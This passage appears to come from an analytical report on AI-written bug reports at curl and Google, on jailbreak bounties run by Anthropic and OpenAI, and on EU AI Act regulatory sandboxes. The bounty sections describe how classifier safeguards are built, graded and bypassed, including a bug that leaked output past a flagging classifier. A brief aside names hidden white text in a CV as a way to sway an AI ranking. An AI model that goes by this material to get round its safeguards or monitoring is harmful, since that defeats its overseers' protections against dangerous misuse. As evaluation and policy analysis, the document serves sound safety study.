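In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined how often this kind of rediscovery happens. They collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. About 15 per cent of the Chromium reports and 21 per cent of the Firefox reports were duplicates. They counted a duplicate as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person.

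Researchers rediscovered 8.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities in Chromium's stable versions, which the public uses, and 4.3 per cent of those that affected only development versions. Atefi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that bugs in stable versions are harder to find, because developers and testers have already removed many of the easy ones. The raw rates don't account for how many people were looking or for how long. The stable versions had 1,297 outside reporters, against 198 for the development versions, and their vulnerabilities stayed open for an average of 81 days, against 12. Both figures are more than six times as high for the stable versions, but the rediscovery rate is only twice as high.

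Rediscoveries were also most common in the first few days after the original report, then fell sharply and continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues inferred that people find a limited pool of bugs quickly, while others may stay hidden for years. Uneven mixtures like this make the overlap formula underestimate the total.

Bounty hunters and attackers may also look in different places. All 37 Chromium vulnerabilities that Atefi and colleagues could identify as exploited by attackers affected stable versions, compared with 79 per cent of the outside reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component in which outside researchers seldom reported vulnerabilities. Only 18 Firefox cases were known, so the pattern could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that attackers have little left to find when bounty hunters often report the same vulnerabilities.

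AI tools make overlap even harder to interpret. Stenberg now receives long, detailed duplicate reports, which he attributes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) to several people running the same tools. Ten matching reports from ten users of one model are closer to one search than to ten independent ones. They show what that model finds easily but give little information about how many bugs remain.

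### The flood of AI-written reports at curl

The curl project opened its bounty in April 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 vulnerabilities, or 15 per cent. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the confirmed share fell below 5 per cent in 2025. Many submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop. One described a function that did not exist and included records of a crash that never happened.

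Obvious slop explains only part of the fall in the confirmed share. Stenberg estimated that it made up about a fifth of submissions in mid-2025. If those reports were all worthless and the rest were as good as before, a confirmed share of 15 per cent would have fallen only to 12 per cent, so the rest must have become worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent them, in ways that were harder to see.

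Such a fall increases the time reviewers spend per valid finding. If they spend an average of *h* hours on each report and a share *v* of reports is valid, each valid finding takes *h*/*v* hours. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that a report occupied three or four people for perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes for as long as three hours each. The table assumes four people per report.

| Time per report | Hours per valid finding at 15% | Hours per valid finding at 5% |
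|---|---|---|
| Half an hour each (2 hours in all) | 13 | 40 |
| Three hours each (12 hours in all) | 80 | 240 |

The review time triples in either case if the average report takes as long to review as before. That average might fall, since the team can dismiss the worst reports in minutes, but a polished false report can take much longer to disprove. Most of the team worked on curl only part-time, some for perhaps three hours a week.

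Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

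The quality of reports soon recovered, but the volume kept growing. By April, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16 per cent, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The end of the rewards may not explain the recovery, because AI tools improved in the same months, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. The increase in volume shows that many people will submit reports even when the project won't pay them.

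Stenberg wrote in October that fabricated reports had almost disappeared since the spring. He explained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent submissions, and that most were accurate. By mid-November he had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. According to Stenberg, one report described a flaw serious enough for the project to move up its October release, which also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

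Each vulnerability found may still take more review time than it used to, even though the share of reports that identify one has recovered. In his October presentation, Stenberg said that each issue takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. If the average report now needs eight hours, a 15 per cent share means 53 hours per vulnerability, more than the 40 hours in the example for 2025. Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day, which would require 20 hours of review a day even at two hours each.

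Counting only vulnerabilities makes the reports look less useful than they are. Anthropic runs a free service that scans important open-source projects, and in November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team confirmed 5 of them (11 per cent), all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and 3 were not bugs at all. The last one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases but usually overstated how serious it was. An earlier review by the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, had a similar outcome. It produced 22 issues, and Stenberg's letter of 12 June 2026 mentions one that the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

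### Google's pause

On 1 October 2026, Google paused product reports to its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. The company blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause did not affect reports already submitted, and Google said its Cloud bounty might still accept some reports that affect Cloud products. Google gave no reopening date but promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

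This account is hard to reconcile with curl's, since Stenberg was describing AI-written reports as mostly accurate in the same month. One possible explanation is that Google was still paying for reports, which may have attracted people willing to submit anything, while curl had stopped paying. The two organisations may also define a valid report differently. Google's rules require a substantial effect on the confidentiality or integrity of user data, so it might reject as invalid many reports that curl would accept as useful bugs. Google has published no figures that would settle the matter.

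### Which remedies might work

A refundable deposit would discourage weak reports, but it could discourage conscientious researchers even more. Suppose a programme charges $100 and returns it only if the report is valid. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of a $5,000 reward expects to gain $100 and lose $98, so filing is barely worth the effort. A conscientious researcher with a 15 per cent chance of a $500 reward expects to gain $75 and lose $85, a net loss of $10. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for other reasons, including the difficulty of handling international payments and disputes, and the risk of excluding people with genuine findings.

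Reputation systems have the opposite weakness. HackerOne lowers a researcher's score when a programme closes a report as not applicable, which matters to established users but not to someone who can open a new account. Programmes could limit how many reports a new account can have open. This would do less harm than refusing newcomers altogether, which would lose the fresh perspectives that make a large crowd useful. The curl project already has a similar limit for proposed code changes, allowing each contributor two at a time.

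Software can do part of triage by rerunning a proof of concept in an isolated environment and rejecting the report if nothing happens. This would catch invented crashes without burdening honest researchers much, since AI tools can now produce good working demonstrations. Judging severity is harder to automate. Stenberg finds that AI tools still struggle to distinguish a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. His presentation quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and at half an hour each, engineers' time to review them would have cost $128,000. The company has an interest in making raw scan results look expensive, but the arithmetic is sound. A better filter for false crashes would not help much if most of the findings were real but trivial.

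The curl project has instead tried to spread the work. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw. He accepts the risk because these flaws do limited damage and the team had rated more than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years below high severity. He does not expect public handling to reduce the total work per report.

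Google has directed researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for repairs should discourage people who have only a scanner's output. It would help a project like curl less, because most of the time there goes into understanding the claim. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability.

Rejecting every report that involves AI would be the simplest remedy, but probably the worst. curl would have ignored nearly all of the year's confirmed vulnerabilities, which attackers with the same tools could also find. The most promising combination is to reproduce every claim automatically, limit how many reports new accounts can have open, and hire more reviewers to judge severity. No programme has yet published a controlled test of these measures.

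### From software bugs to model flaws

People who test AI models also choose between targets, so a large reward for one difficult flaw will probably attract more expert effort than a small increase in every reward. The formula for review hours works for any kind of report, but Google's elasticities come from web services in 2024, so they cannot predict how many more jailbreaks a higher reward would bring in.

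Reproducing an attack on a model takes longer, because the attack may work only some of the time and somebody may have to read each answer to decide whether it is harmful. AI can generate thousands of variations on one prompt, so a model bounty that accepts every wording as a new finding could face a worse flood of reports than curl did.

Model flaws are also hard to count, because no line of code shows that two reports have the same cause. Suppose one team finds 40 working jailbreak prompts and another finds 30, with 3 prompts almost identical. If each wording counts as a separate flaw, the overlap formula gives a total of 400. If engineers instead group the prompts by technique, the lists might shrink to 10 and 9 techniques, with 6 in common, and the formula would give 15.

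## What jailbreak bounties have measured

Jailbreak bounties avoid part of this counting problem by defining success in advance. The organiser gives every participant the same short list of forbidden questions and reserves the largest prize for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic has published detailed figures from several of these contests, and OpenAI runs a similar one.

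### How the contests work

The organiser usually vets applicants, since it is asking them to extract dangerous information. Accepted applicants get access to a model guarded by classifiers, which are AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop it if it appears to produce forbidden material. Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional classifiers" because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Participants try to get the model to answer forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

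Someone then has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method that Anthropic's later bounties largely kept. They put each question to a model without safeguards and had a language model turn the answers into a checklist of key points. Another model then counted how many of those points a participant's answer contained. The answer passed if its count was at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

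The largest prize is for universal jailbreaks because Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about people without scientific training, who would need reliable help at many steps and could not recognise a wrong answer. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten independent steps, the attacker gets all ten answers only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6^10). Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. The argument also does not cover an expert who needs only one missing detail.

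### The 2024 prototype test

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The participants knew how the system was built. They had ten questions to answer, could earn up to $15,000 per report, and for most of the programme could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

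Nobody found a method that passed on all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked.

From usage logs and those surveys, Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the lower end of the interval.

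The prototype achieved this result while refusing about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, a rate too high for a commercial product. A classifier that refused everything would never be jailbroken, so the result of a jailbreak bounty means little without the refusal rate.

The choice of questions and the grading also affected the outcome. Participants got the model to answer the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different set of ten could have produced a different result. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading checklist, and that many answers were less useful than their scores suggested. The payment rule, on the other hand, may have lowered scores, since participants who had reached half the unguarded model's detail had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack.

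One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. But an attacker would not care which component failed, so the finding of no universal jailbreaks applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system people were attacking.

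### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next reduced the number of refusals. It tested an updated system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86 per cent succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The jailbreak success rates describe a fixed set of prompts, whereas a person who is refused can try something else.

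From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The other two had used methods that it did not consider general enough to count as universal.

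The company offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added awards for two other winners, and paid $55,000 in total to the four winners, one of them a team of two. The successes may have come late because the prizes were announced late, because people needed several days to learn the system's weaknesses, or both.

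The universal jailbreak does not show that the February system was weaker than the prototype. If each participant in both contests had a 1 in 339 chance of finding one, there would be a 58 per cent chance that none of the 183 active participants in 2024 found one. The true chance per person in February may have been lower, because 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so the count appears to leave out anyone who tried that question and failed.

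Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them.

The grader also made mistakes. It declined to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, including 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. When only one or two people succeed, a few grading errors could change the main result.

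### Four safeguards compared

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards of up to $25,000. It moved the participants to the new Claude Opus 4 later that month. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported results for four generations of safeguards, again with eight questions.

The last-generation system used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's reply. The second used a single "exchange" classifier that read the reply together with the request, which caught more attacks but needed 50 per cent more computing. The third screened all traffic with a classifier that needed little computing and sent about a tenth of it to a stronger one. The production system replaced the screening classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal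 activity.

Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk flaws, which they defined as attacks that passed on at least six of the eight questions:

| Safeguard | Guarded model | High-risk flaws | Queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
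| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals come from applying the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, to the published numbers. A count of 13 is compatible with an underlying average from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing those limits by 695 thousand queries gives the range of 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries.

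Anthropic described the production system as having the lowest successful attack rate of any approach it had tested. Its observed rate was the lowest, but the four intervals overlap so much that a single rate of 0.015 flaws per thousand queries would fit every row. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 flaws found in the two systems.

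The systems may still differ in strength even though their intervals overlap. The three newer ones together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. Replacing the last-generation design therefore plausibly helped, but the data give no reliable ranking of the three replacements. Even under ideal conditions, a test would need about 2.5 million queries on each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a flaw rate half that of the oldest system.

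### Why the comparison is weaker than the intervals suggest

The Poisson calculation treats each query as an independent attempt, but participants may spend days refining one idea over hundreds of queries. One skilled person may also find several related flaws. If five people had found all 13 flaws in the last-generation system, the result would depend heavily on whether those five took part, and the true interval would be much wider.

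The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier under test. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other work. This filter is sensible, but a stricter classifier would put more users above 5 per cent and so add their queries to the total. The flaw rate could then fall even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

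Anthropic also changed the contest between the tests of the second and third systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. Practice material should help people find flaws. Lower pay for narrower attacks could discourage people from reporting a method that works on six questions, even though that method would still count as a high-risk flaw. Since Google's bounty showed that rewards redirect effort, these changes alone might have raised or lowered the count.

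The models being guarded also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much between the first two systems, because earlier tests had shown that resistance depended mainly on the classifiers. Their argument is reasonable, but a contest that changed only the classifier would have tested it.

The evidence for the production system's low computing needs and refusal rate is stronger than the evidence for its robustness. It needs 3.5 per cent of the extra computing that the last-generation classifiers needed, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic during a month-long trial. Cunningham and colleagues could measure both quantities on large amounts of traffic, without waiting for somebody to find a rare flaw. Even if the system were no harder to break than its predecessor, it would provide the same protection with much less computing.

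### What a bounty with no findings shows

No participant found a universal jailbreak in either the two-stage or the production system, if a universal jailbreak must pass on all eight questions. Elsewhere, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, and an attack that passes on six of eight would arguably meet that definition. At that threshold, the count would be five for the two-stage system and one for the production system.

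Under the stricter definition, the production system had zero universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, so by the 3/*n* rule its true rate is probably below 3/198,000, or about one in 66,000. This limit is too loose to show an improvement over the last-generation system, which had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a system would still produce none in 198,000 queries about 32 per cent of the time.

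The evidence for the two-stage system is better because participants sent it 569,000 queries. If it were as weak as the last-generation system, the chance of that many queries producing no universal jailbreak would be only about 4 per cent. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in it.

The statistical limit may have been correct for people like the bounty's participants working under the bounty's conditions, but a specialist team is a different group with different resources. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers unprotected versions of the company's models, internal documents and live classifier scores. The company argues that bounties attract many people with varied ideas, while expert teams can find subtler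 flaws that require deep technical knowledge. A company that relied on a bounty alone would have no measure of these subtler flaws.

The choice of *n* also changes how reassuring the limit looks. None of the 183 active participants in the 2024 test found a universal jailbreak, so the limit is 3/183, or 1.6 per cent per person. At that rate, up to 16 of 1,000 equally skilled and persistent attackers could succeed. A limit per query looks far smaller, but an attacker can send thousands of queries and needs only one method that works. The limit per person is usually more relevant to a regulator, although it applies only if real attackers resemble the volunteers.

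A bounty also provides no information about places where the safeguards are switched off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its biology classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. No bounty participant could have discovered this by attacking a model with the classifiers on. The programming error in the 2024 test, by contrast, was discovered because it affected the system participants were using.

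### Time and cost as measures

Developers reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present for any developer. It therefore tries to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to catch attackers through monitoring. To help with this, it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days.

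Someone who needs 30 hours to break a system will probably trigger the classifiers many times, giving the company many chances to notice and close the account. A bounty leaves out this defence because the organiser wants participants to continue. An undetected attack could therefore take longer than the time measured in a contest.

Published times are hard to compare because they often describe only the people who succeeded. The person who found the production system's one high-risk flaw reported spending 30 hours on it, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The 30 hours is an estimate of how long a successful attacker might take, while the 1,736 hours is an estimate of the total effort per success. With only one success, the plausible range for the second estimate is about 310 to 69,000 hours.

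Cunningham and colleagues also note that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. But the minimum tends to rise when there are fewer findings, even if each is equally difficult, just as the fastest of 13 people will usually be quicker than one person chosen at random. The minimum therefore partly repeats the information in the count of flaws and should not count as separate evidence of strength. Cunningham and colleagues use the rate per query as their main measure because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

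The prize was also small for the effort. If 1,736 hours of work had produced one universal jailbreak worth $35,000, the average pay would have been about $20 an hour, and most participants would have earned nothing. A prize may therefore go unclaimed partly because the pay is low. A buyer who could use a jailbreak for crime might value it at far more than $35,000.

The bounties on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show how much the results depend on who is searching. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty on the model's cybersecurity safeguards involved about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A separate private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak, which puts an upper bound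 of about 0.15 per cent on the success rate per submission.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, bypassed the safeguards for some single requests within a few hours. After about two days it could also get the model to take some harmful actions over several steps, but it could not complete long attacks. The institute warned that the time and effort it spent did not measure the safeguards' relative strength, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) nevertheless concludes from all the tests that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is fair for long, complex attacks but too strong for single requests, given how quickly the institute got some of them through.

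The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also offers less protection once somebody has found one. The first attacker may spend hundreds of hours, but anyone who receives the instructions can use them until the developer blocks the jailbreak. To judge how long the protection lasts, a regulator would need to know how quickly the developer detects and fixes jailbreaks, as well as how long people take to find them.

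### When a narrow jailbreak matters

Counting universal jailbreaks also doesn't measure how serious a narrower one is. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

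The company argued that this was a minor bypass, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by then, but that had not settled whether the model was safe enough to sell.

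Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic draft scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- On how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others obtain it?

The total score determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated level 0 regardless of its other scores. The developer may raise the final level but not lower it.

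Such a scale would let a bounty's organizers report more than whether somebody won the largest prize. The score depends heavily on the first question, though, and the answer changes as other models improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score 0 today. A developer with a strong competitor would therefore find it easier to call its own jailbreaks minor, so somebody else should check the comparison.

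### The current biology bounties

Under the terms in force in May 2026, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of biological questions. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The programme has no closing date, and accepted participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced deployed model and its current classifiers. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, which would help answer the question that discovery times leave open. Since the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic has accepted reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through a separate HackerOne programme.

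OpenAI has changed its biology bounty several times. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 with ten questions for ChatGPT agent. In August, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered all ten questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the list to five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application.

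Halving the number of questions from ten to five can make a universal jailbreak much easier. If a method has an independent 80 per cent chance of working on each question, it has an 11 per cent chance of working on all ten and a 33 per cent chance of working on all five. The five new questions may have been harder, but outsiders cannot compare the two rounds without details of the questions and the grading.

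OpenAI made its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) private and ongoing on 9 July 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until 27 July and only GPT-5.6 after that. The announcement gives no results from the earlier rounds, not even the number of participants or winners. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, because it wanted better researchers or because it now considers a jailbreak more dangerous. Without the number of attempts and successes, outsiders cannot calculate even the rough limits that Anthropic's figures allow.

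*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a different kind of test of OpenAI's biology safeguards, which began about three weeks before the model's public release on 17 November. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside group, several versions of the model, including one without the separate biology classifiers. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused a test set of requests for help in evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all from the start, so a bounty on the finished product could easily have missed the underlying weakness.

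## How an AI system passes through an EU regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox brings in an outsider earlier than a bounty on a finished product, which comes too late to affect most of the developer's decisions. In the European Union, that outsider is a public authority with powers under the AI Act. Articles 57 to 61 of the Act set out the procedure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives the current wording, including the EU's July 2026 changes.

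Under the Act, a provider can develop, train and test an innovative AI system in a sandbox. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. Taking part is voluntary, so a firm can lawfully sell a high-risk system without entering a sandbox.

Suppose a small firm wants to sell the hypothetical hiring system to employers but does not know how the Act's rules on bias apply to gaps in a CV.

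### Getting in

The firm can apply alone or together with an employer that would use the system. Article 58 requires selection criteria that are "transparent and fair", and the authority must give its decision within three months.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, admitted a system only if it was not yet on the market or was about to undergo a substantial modification. An employer who came to suspect bias in a system it had already bought could not have brought that system in unless the provider was planning a major change. The draft told authorities to consider five things when choosing between applicants:

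- the legal or practical difficulty that makes a sandbox necessary
- how much regulators could learn from the project
- its benefit to the public
- its maturity and economic viability
- how innovative the system is

The Commission has since adopted the final regulation. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website that follows EU law, reproduces its recitals (the explanatory statements that open an EU law). The recitals keep broadly the same considerations and add that a system can count as innovative because it has new safeguards for fundamental rights. Authorities may also consider how many projects they can handle and temporarily favour particular sectors. Applicants can appeal against a refusal.

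Small and medium-sized firms have priority and pay nothing, apart from any exceptional costs the authority has warned them about. Public bodies get the same terms. Larger companies may have to pay what their participation costs the authority.

These criteria suit a scheme meant to teach regulators about new technology, but they produce an unrepresentative group of systems. Every participant has volunteered for supervision, and the authority has picked applicants whose systems raise instructive legal questions. A firm that suspects serious problems with its product has a reason not to apply. Good results in a sandbox are therefore weak evidence about high-risk AI systems in general.

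### Agreeing on a plan

The firm and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The Commission's draft also required the plan to specify an end date, the legal duties the project would cover and whether the system processed personal data. If the firm wants to test the system on real people, the plan for that test becomes part of the sandbox plan.

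The plan for the hiring system might cover two duties, preventing bias and ensuring human oversight. The firm would first run 1,000 pairs of CVs through the system, identical except that one CV in each pair includes a year of maternity leave. Recruiters at one employer would then use the system's rankings for three months but still read every CV. The plan limits what a sandbox can find, much as a bug bounty's scope limits what researchers report. If the plan left out cybersecurity, for example, the project might never reveal whether hidden white text in a CV could change its ranking.

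The plan should also define what counts as a failure. If the two sides agree beforehand that a gap of more than 20 places is unacceptable, neither can later decide that 30 places was tolerable. The Act requires a methodology but does not set such thresholds.

### Testing and supervision

During the project the authority provides "guidance, supervision and support". It helps the firm identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and find out whether measures against them work. The Act does not require the authority to run any tests, so the firm's engineers may produce all the evidence while officials review it. Readers of the results therefore need to know who did the testing.

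A data protection authority must take part in supervising any project that involves personal data. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health; the environment; energy; transport and critical infrastructure; or public administration. Participants may use this data only if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate for the task. They must keep it in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards, and the project may not lead to decisions about the people concerned.

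A hospital's diagnostic system could meet these conditions, but a commercial hiring tool probably could not, so the firm would need another legal basis for testing it on old CVs. The Act separately allows the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems and models.

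If testing reveals a significant risk, the firm must reduce it. For example, if the recruiters stop reading the CVs that the system ranks low, the firm could hide each ranking until a recruiter has scored the CV. If the recruiters then changed their scores to match the ranking, and no other measure worked, the authority could suspend the test or end the firm's participation, and would have to inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act.

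Authorities keep their ordinary powers throughout, but the Act requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Ahern points out that national authorities have to facilitate and guide firms' work while supervising them and enforcing the law. An official who has spent six months helping a firm may hesitate to stop its project. Other regulators can provide some check on this reluctance if they take part.

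### The exit report and what it is worth

When the project ends, the authority writes its exit report and, on request, gives the firm written proof of the activities "successfully carried out". The firm can use both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk products before sale, must take them "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The same duty applies to market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale.

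Neither document is a certificate. The recitals that Europalov reproduces say that leaving a sandbox is not approval to sell the system and creates no presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to start by assuming that the system complies. The Act gives that presumption to systems that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

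The value of the exit report depends on the product. A notified body might assess an AI medical device faster because the report already covers some of the tests. The Act lets the provider of a hiring system carry out the conformity assessment itself, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. The report would mainly help that provider if a market surveillance authority asked questions later. It could also be useful to employers, because the sandbox authority may be the only public authority that examined the system before it went on sale.

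However, employers may never see the report. The authority can publish it only if the firm agrees, and even the Commission needs the firm's consent to read it. A firm could show customers a favourable report but withhold an unfavourable one. Authorities must publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons, but the Act does not require these to identify individual systems. An exit report counts as verification, but people who rely on the system may have to trust the authority's inspection without seeing its results.

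### Protection from fines, but not from claims

A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. This protection covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on it.

If the hiring firm follows its plan and the trial still treats some applicants unlawfully, the firm escapes a fine under the AI Act, but an applicant who lost a job because of the ranking can sue for damages. If the data protection authority took no part in the sandbox, it can still fine the firm under data protection law. If the firm quietly extends the trial to a second employer, it breaks the plan and also loses its protection from fines under the AI Act.

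This protection is useful mainly once the recruiters start using the system on real applicants. Article 2 already exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so the firm could run its 1,000 pairs of CVs on its own computers without risking a fine under the Act.

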